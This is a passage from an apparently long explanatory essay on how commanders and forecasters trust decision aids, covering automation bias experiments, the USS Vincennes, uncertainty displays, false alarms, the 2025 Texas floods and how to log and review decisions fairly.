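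The experiment has other limits. The advice was right only about half the time, whatever the label said. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them would have done best to ignore the advice. Responding to the "well tested" label was reasonable given what they had been told, but on average it did not help them. Civilians had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking the advice. The survey also could not test the other form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

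Defense One (2026) wrote that West Point's emphasis on AI "seemed to work". The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but they took the survey three years after the civilians did, when chatbots were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. In their analysis, participants' AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation.

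### Does knowing more about AI help?

The 702 civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the survey to study the effect of AI background (knowledge, familiarity and experience combined). People with the least background switched their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence: people who know nothing about AI distrust it, a little knowledge makes them trust it too much, and further knowledge corrects the error.

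The measure counts switches towards right and wrong advice alike, so the fall from 25% to 16% could also mean that the best-informed people missed more good advice. Few respondents were near the top of the index, since three-quarters scored below 0.32 out of a possible 1. Still, the result gives a headquarters a reason to test officers after a short AI course, because a little training might make them trust the system more without helping them find its mistakes.

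### The Israeli targeting experiment

Michael Gross, Ryan Shandler and Yahli Shereshevsky studied people much closer to real targeting decisions. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025) describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

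*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion and adds that explanations made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

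Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is one study with clear limits. One limit is that participants could trust software less than people and still trust both too much. For example, if they approved 60% of unsound strikes when a human officer recommended them and 50% when the software did, they would trust the officer more but still follow the software's wrong advice half the time.

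The Israeli and West Point results can both be right because the participants had different tasks. The cadets identified aircraft, and in the easier rounds they could check the answer themselves. They also knew how well tested their adviser was. The Israelis decided whether to approve a strike, and could judge the intelligence behind it only from what the display showed them. People may care less whether advice comes from a machine once they have some other way to judge its quality, which would fit both results. This is a guess, since the experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

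Both experiments also left out pressures that may cause overtrust in a real headquarters. Staff at Central Command reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence to save time. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, the organisation could still act on bad advice even if a survey showed that every officer was suitably sceptical.

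### When accepting more advice does harm

The disappearance of the Israeli gap is a success for explanations only if the extra detail helped people separate sound strikes from unsound ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, 10 of them on the wrong building, and explanations raise the approval rate from 60% to 75% for sound and unsound proposals alike. The average number of approved strikes on the wrong building would then rise from 6 to 7.5, and more civilians would die.

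Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces often refrain for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot strike everything. In his illustration, human analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. If a headquarters counted each correctly identified target it declined to attack as a case of algorithm aversion, it would push its officers towards striking everything the law allows. It should therefore apply the four outcomes only to factual claims, such as "this vehicle is a missile launcher", and not to the decision to attack.

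### What happened on the USS *Vincennes*

The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's combat system, Aegis. Adm. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the findings that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was left to the crew's judgment.

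The crew's first important mistake was to trust a machine reading too much. When an operator checked the airliner's transponder, a radio that answers with an identification code, the equipment picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14. The code appeared only once. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the check at the airfield, and it would not follow the airliner unless the operator moved it by hand.

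After that, the crew disregarded correct machine data. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing, but a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up, although his own display would have shown the opposite. Navy medical experts thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted his perception. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire.

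It is unclear whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings, but Gen. George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe was not a neutral judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, while the investigation found it climbing and inside the corridor.

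The *Vincennes* is therefore a good example of overtrust and dismissal occurring within minutes of each other, though not of a crew overruling a machine's identification. After the incident, Crowe recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, so that the commander would not have to look elsewhere. Likewise, if a fact could reverse the commander's order, an advisory system should show it where the commander is already looking.

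### Recording an estimate before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have an officer write down an estimate before the system displays its own. If the officer writes 40% and the screen then shows 70%, somebody has a reason to ask why the estimates differ. The officer may know of a ford that the system doesn't, or may have missed a radio intercept.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Having officers answer before they see the advice is a plausible way to do that, but the West Point experiment cannot show whether it works because every participant answered first. Answering first could also make officers defend their initial answer, and the cadets kept theirs most of the time.

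The clearer benefit of noting the officer's judgment before the advice is that it gives reviewers a record. Without one, they cannot tell whether the advice changed anything, so they cannot count the four outcomes. A staff officer can make the note when the first reports arrive, which takes seconds and none of the commander's time. In the last two minutes before a deadline, making the note should not delay the advice.

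### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

A language model's answer may combine a well-known fact with a shaky inference, so a single confidence figure for the whole answer doesn't show which part is weak. Marking confidence separately for each part had mixed effects in the best test among the studies here.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links to check the answers. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. Each of the others saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least sure of.

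| What participants saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|
| One score for the answer | Less confidence in their own answers; no rise in agreement with the AI |
| A score for each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers; less outside checking; no rise in agreement |
| Shading on uncertain words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the three displays reliably made people more accurate. Perhaps people assumed unshaded words were safe and treated the diagram of reasoning steps as if somebody had already checked it. The participants were not medical experts, and the model, GPT-4o mini, is old. The researchers also deliberately left its uncertainty scores uncorrected, including overconfident ones, so better scores might have helped more.

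The result is still a reason for caution about detailed displays, including the five-line one suggested earlier for the rigged bridge. Staff who read "Main assumption: the bridge is the only crossing" may feel that someone is already dealing with it. Turning the line into a task with a named person and a deadline would be safer, such as "Ford not checked. Capt. Lind to ask the engineers by 0100." The display could then show whether anyone had done it.

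### Explanations

The evidence on explanations is inconsistent. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion, but Villavicencio and colleagues cite studies in which they had no effect or made people rely on the AI too much. In one study they cite, showing people every step of a language model's work made them more critical but overloaded them, and the team's performance did not improve. In their review, Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

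A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is worse than no explanation. An explanation is probably most useful when the officer can compare it with something outside the system. For example, "The site matches the pattern of a military compound" is hard to check, while "The latest record of the site's use dates from 2013; the latest image is from this morning" gives the officer a record and an image to compare. For the school in Minab, that comparison might have revealed the new fence.

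The reports about ignored warnings at Central Command suggest that an explanation is of little use when nobody has time to check it. If a strike can wait an hour, the software could keep the target off the approved list until a named person confirms the site's current use. If delay could have irreversible consequences, the commander should be able to override the hold, and the software should log the override.

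### Training with planted errors

People check a machine less when it is nearly always right, so improving a system can make its remaining errors more dangerous. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

This is a good reason to plant errors in exercises so that officers practise finding them, but it is only indirect evidence that this training works. The planted errors should resemble likely faults, such as an outdated image, a decoy or three reports that all come from one drone pass. The exercises should also include correct advice that looks odd, because officers who expect a trick can score well on the planted errors by rejecting everything.

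Suppose the staff in the landing reject 10% of right "go" recommendations and follow 40% of wrong ones. After training, they follow only 20% of the wrong ones, but have become suspicious and reject 15% of the right ones. Whether the training helped depends on how often the system is wrong:

| Wrong recommendations per 100 | Avoidable loss before training | Avoidable loss after training |
|---|---|---|
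| 5 | 350 | 365 |
| 15 | 650 | 495 |

These figures assign a loss of 80 to each wrong "go" that staff follow and 20 to each right one they reject. With 5 wrong recommendations, for example, staff reject 9.5 right ones and follow 2 wrong ones before training, so the loss is 9.5 × 20 + 2 × 80 = 350. Training reduces the loss with the less accurate system but slightly increases it with the more accurate one, even though staff follow half as many wrong recommendations after it.

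A training exercise needs many more errors than the real system makes, or the staff would face too few to learn from or to measure. Trainers should tell the staff that the error rate is inflated, and then recalculate the losses from the exercise using the error rate from the system's own tests. Planting errors in live operations would be reckless, since somebody might act on one.

### A signal for when to trust the system

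Software could also try to show the officer which advice to trust. Henrique and Santos built an indicator that estimates the best choice from the facts of a case and everyone's opinions, including the AI's. It marks each opinion that matches this estimate as one to trust. The indicator learns from the rewards that followed earlier choices. On data from three earlier studies, choices based on it earned 10% to 38% more than the original participants' choices.

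Nobody saw the indicator while making those decisions, so the test does not show how people would respond to it. In practice, the indicator is another model that the commander must decide whether to believe. It also needs prompt feedback on many similar decisions, which an army seldom gets for its most serious ones.

### Adjusting the displayed probability

A more radical proposal is to change the number itself. In experiments on gambling choices, people tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes this with a weighting function:

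*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ / [*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ]¹ᐟᵞ

Here *p* is the stated probability, *w*(*p*) is the weight people give it, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ at 0.71, a figure from a survey of Americans, people treat 90% as about 79% and 20% as about 25%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the inverse of this function to the probability before displaying it. If the true probability is 80%, the system displays about 90%, which the reader then treats as 80%.

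They tested this online with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 forecasts from one of five versions of the system. People's choices followed the adjusted, calibrated probabilities more closely than the ordinary calibrated ones. Calibration alone made little difference. The participants did not say they trusted the adjusted forecasts more.

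The experiment measured only the correlation between the forecasts and people's decisions, not whether the decisions improved. The adjustment also spreads the displayed numbers further apart, which can raise the correlation even if people respond to each number as before. Some better evidence for the general idea comes from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Nizri and colleagues, in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI model appeared more confident than it was.

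The adjustment could be disastrous for a commander with an agreed threshold. Suppose the true chance of bad weather is 25% and the threshold for cancelling is 20%. The adjusted display shows about 19%, so the commander sails. The adjustment is meant to cancel a bias that arises when people weigh a probability by feel, but this commander is only comparing two numbers. The same error would affect any calculation in which an officer uses the 19%, and any other system that averages it with unadjusted forecasts.

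The honesty objection is just as serious. The system would show a commander a risk of 19% when its best estimate is 25%, and the commander would have to answer for an order based on the false figure. Telling commanders about the adjustment would not solve this, because those who know the numbers are distorted may try to correct them, each by a different amount. If the adjustment is kept secret and someone discovers it after a disaster, officers will have good reason to doubt every other number on the screen.

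Even if no display is neutral, as a defender could argue, a headquarters can correct false impressions openly without changing the number. Calling a 25% risk "unlikely" influences the reader, and people may misread the accurate figure too. The headquarters can show the 25% beside the 20% threshold, state that the risk is above the limit, and add that one landing in four would meet bad weather. If officers still act as if the risk were smaller or larger than it is, exercises can reveal the habit so that they can learn to correct it.

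## Changed forecasts, false alarms and missed warnings

A commander who hears "10% chance of bad weather" at midnight and "25%" at 3 a.m. may begin to doubt the system, even if both figures were sound when it gave them. Weather forecasters worry about this, and some delay changes to avoid looking unreliable. In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State to expect historic winds on Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they did not lower the forecast at once. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

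### Whether changing a forecast costs trust

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes that storm and tests whether the forecasters' worry is justified. As in the study by Su and colleagues, psychology students (692 in three experiments) advised schools to close if they expected six inches of snow or more. Here the same forecaster issued both forecasts, one two days ahead and the other a day ahead. After learning how much snow fell, the students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

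| Forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Forecast errors reduced trust more than forecast changes did in all three experiments. The difference was smallest in the third, which was the fairest comparison because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch line. In that experiment, an error lowered trust by about 0.45 points and a change lowered it by about 0.35.

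Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not give up accuracy to look consistent. The advice is right, but the trust ratings support it only weakly. Suppose that, given new data, an updated forecast has an 80% chance of being right and the old one has a 20% chance. Weighted by those chances, the average trust ratings in the three experiments are 3.18, 3.22 and 3.15 for a forecaster who updates, and 3.06, 3.19 and 3.23 for one who keeps the old forecast. The differences are small, and in the third experiment the forecaster who keeps the old forecast is trusted slightly more.

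The better argument against smoothing forecasts is still that, in the hypothetical landing, a commander who sees 10% when the risk has risen to 25% will sail instead of cancelling. Steady forecasts did not build lasting trust either, since trust changed significantly over time in only one of the 24 series of forecasts that the researchers examined.

The students also coped well with changed forecasts. An extra inch in the later forecast raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, compared with at most 0.13 inches for an extra inch in the earlier one. They took a change as a sign of uncertainty. In the second experiment, when the final forecast was four inches, they recommended closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not.

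A headquarters can check its forecast log for smoothing. After a rise in a sound forecast, the next change should average about zero. If rises tend to follow rises, someone is reporting the bad news gradually instead of all at once.

These experiments tested small changes in the forecast and did not test changes in the advice. Burgeno and Joslyn suspect that people may be less tolerant of an adviser who says "evacuate" and then "stay". When a recommendation switches from "go" to "cancel", the display should therefore explain why: "25%, up from 10% at midnight. The 0230 ship report shows the storm moving faster. The risk is now above the 20% limit for cancelling."

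### Why most alarms can be false

A system with a low threshold will raise many false alarms even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose it sounds an alarm whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds the landing's 20% threshold, and gives these forecasts over 100 days:

| Forecast | Days | Days with bad weather | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | No |
| 25% | 32 | 8 | Yes |
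| 50% | 8 | 4 | Yes |

The system sounds 40 alarms, and 28 of them (70%) are false. If the days are independent, a given run of five alarms has about a one-in-six chance of being entirely false.

Staff who are tired of false alarms might raise the threshold to 40%. The false alarms would then fall from 28 to 4, but landings would go ahead in bad weather on 11 days instead of 3. With a loss of 20 for each cancellation and 100 for each landing in bad weather, the total loss would rise from 1,100 to 1,260, so the original threshold was sensible despite its 28 false alarms.

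Before the first alarm, the commander should be told to expect about seven in ten to be false. The staff can also check that figure against the results. If 39 of the 40 alarms turn out to be false, the problem is with the probabilities, not the threshold.

### The cry wolf effect

False alarms can still do harm if people stop responding. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with 354 participants who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants had a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the aid raised a false alarm.

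People followed the advice less when false alarms were more common, a significant but moderate effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. An aid that gives hardly any false alarms will also fail to recommend salting the roads on many nights when it would be worthwhile.

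Adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions. This fits the arithmetic above: someone who reads "25%" knows that the alarm will probably be false, and so has no reason to feel deceived when it is. But the probability has to reflect the actual chance of the event. In their first experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn gave half the students probabilities of 30% to 60% for heavy snow, and found no benefit. Heavy snow followed half the time whatever the figure, so the students couldn't use the probabilities to predict it.

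Field evidence on false alarms is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. A rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that their beliefs about false alarms did not match their counties' actual rates. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths.

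False alarms caused by faulty equipment are a separate problem. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren has gone off by mistake so often that people have stopped reacting. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Adding a probability to the warning would not help, because the siren was not responding to any danger. A headquarters should count such faults separately and repair them, since they make people less willing to tolerate the false alarms that cannot be avoided.

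### The Texas floods of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed at least 135 people in central Texas, most of them in Kerr County. Two official inquiries make it possible to separate forecast errors from failures to pass the forecast on or act on it: the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

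The forecast before the July 2025 Texas flood identified the danger but understated the rain. At 1:18 p.m. on 3 July, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch, which means that flooding is possible but not certain. It mentioned one to three inches of rain, with five to seven in isolated places, but about ten to fifteen inches fell over the upper river. Kerr County Lead's *The Monster in the Canyon* reports that a national forecasting centre alerted forecasters in the region that evening to "concerning trends" that could bring more than three inches an hour. The headline of Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025) is therefore right that forecasters identified the threat, but it overstates how accurately they predicted the amount of rain.

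The amount of notice people got depended on where they were. At 1:14 a.m. the local forecast office sent a flash flood warning to mobile phones in an area that included the community of Hunt. The river there reached flood stage at about 3:00, 106 minutes later, so the warning easily met the Weather Service's goal of 65 minutes' notice.

At 3:33 the office forecast moderate flooding in Kerrville, about nine miles downstream, but in a type of warning that does not go to phones, emergency broadcasts or weather radio. The phone warning went out at 5:34, about 26 minutes before the river reached flood stage. The forecasters therefore knew of a danger two hours before most residents could have heard about it from them.

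The Weather Service's parent agency objected that the 65-minute goal applies to the average of many warnings, and that the local office had averaged 99 minutes of warning across 43 floods that week. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that an average would hide the differences between communities. A headquarters scoring its own system should likewise look at each unit's warning time, because a unit that gets 26 minutes cannot use the 106 minutes another unit got.

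The forecasters also struggled to reach the people who might have told them what was happening. The river's South Fork has no gauges upstream of Hunt, so at 3:38 they began calling the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19.

The coordinator was ill, on approved leave and asleep, and had no deputy on watch. The county's top elected official was away. As far as the committees know, nobody from the county had joined the state's planning call the previous morning. The county's plan called for "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning and listed evacuating low-lying areas as a possible step, but nobody on duty was responsible for starting the plan.

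Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt, lost 25 campers, two counselors and its co-director. Many people there received the 1:14 warning, but the camp had no procedure for responding to one, and its written instructions told everyone to stay in their cabins during a flood. The co-director, who was awake and watching the weather, began moving campers by vehicle at about 3:00, a few cabins at a time. The committees concluded that everyone could still have walked to higher ground at that point, but nobody used the loudspeakers to tell them to go.

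Repeated false alarms are unlikely to explain the camp's slow response, because only two flash flood warnings had covered the camp during its summer season between October 2007 and July 2025. A lack of practice seems more likely.

An alert to a commander needs a named recipient, a deputy and an action agreed in advance. If the watch officer doesn't confirm it within, say, three minutes, the software should alert the deputy and show the sender that nobody has answered. Better equipment cannot replace these arrangements. Texas has approved $50 million for warning systems, water monitoring and other disaster infrastructure in the Hill Country, according to Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country*, but a siren or sensor still needs someone on duty who knows what to do when it gives a warning.

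Some missed warnings occur even when the system works properly. In the 100-day example, three of the 15 days of bad weather followed a forecast of 5%, and a calibrated system with that threshold was bound to miss a few.

### Trust after an error

People may give up on software more quickly than on a person after such a miss. In the classic study, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

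Later experiments suggest that this reaction can change. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger, Adam and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and software advisers they did not know. After seeing the advisers make errors, people relied on them to different degrees, but this difference disappeared if the adviser visibly learned from experience. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

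If officers could change the system's number, its record would no longer measure the system's own accuracy. They could enter their own estimate beside it instead, but it is unclear whether this would have the same effect as changing the number. The West Point and Israeli experiments can't answer that question because they did not follow anyone through months of successes and errors.

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, and the staff can work out roughly how much. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the system has a serious fault, in which bad weather follows 40% of its "10%" forecasts. It then forecasts 10% and a storm arrives. A faulty system would produce that result four times as often as a sound one, so the chance of a fault rises to

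(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.17

A second storm after the next 10% forecast would raise it to 46%. One miss is therefore a reason to inspect the system, and two in a row are a reason to stop relying on it for that kind of forecast until someone finds the cause. Fixing the fault may not restore trust at once. Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier work in which the damage from inaccurate forecasts lasted long after they improved.

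### What to record

These checks require the headquarters to keep each forecast exactly as the commander saw it. The Texas inquiry had to allow for delays in the data forecasters saw. River readings came every 15 minutes and took another six or seven to reach the forecasters, so the newest figure on their screens could be more than 20 minutes old. A reviewer who sees only the final, corrected river levels will think the danger was obvious sooner than it was.

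The log should also record the agreed threshold, who received the advice and when, what the commander ordered and why, and what happened afterwards. Staff can easily leave gaps in a crisis. For example, the forecast office's log lists six calls with the county coordinator on 4 and 5 July but doesn't record what was said. Software can save the display, the times and the confirmations automatically, so staff only have to add the reasons.

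### Reviewing a decision fairly

A good decision can end badly. Suppose the agreed rule lets a commander sail on a calibrated 10% forecast of a storm but requires a reason for sailing at 25%. If reviewers look only at results, they will blame a commander who sails at 10% and is unlucky enough to meet a storm, and praise one who sails at 25% without giving a reason and happens to find calm water.

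The simplest protection is to hide the outcome from reviewers until they have written down their verdict. They get the log up to the moment of the order and judge whether the staff had defined the event, whether the right people had the forecast in time, and whether the order fitted the threshold or came with a good reason for departing from it. Hiding the outcome won't work for a famous disaster, since everyone knows how it ended, so the review should also include ordinary decisions picked at random, which will turn up lucky escapes that nobody would otherwise have examined.

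The outcome then goes into the calibration table, but the option the commander rejected may have no outcome to enter. If the fleet stays in port, the staff can still see whether the weather turned bad and score the forecast, but they cannot see how the landing would have gone. Similarly, no one can know how many people would have lived if the Kerr County coordinator had answered the phone at 3:38. The committees' finding that the campers could have walked to safety is firmer because it rests on measured distances, photographs and witnesses' accounts of the water's depth.

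Where there is no such evidence, the log entry should be "unknown". Counting every cancelled landing as a disaster avoided would credit the system with 40 correct alarms in the 100-day example, although the weather turned bad after only 12 of them.
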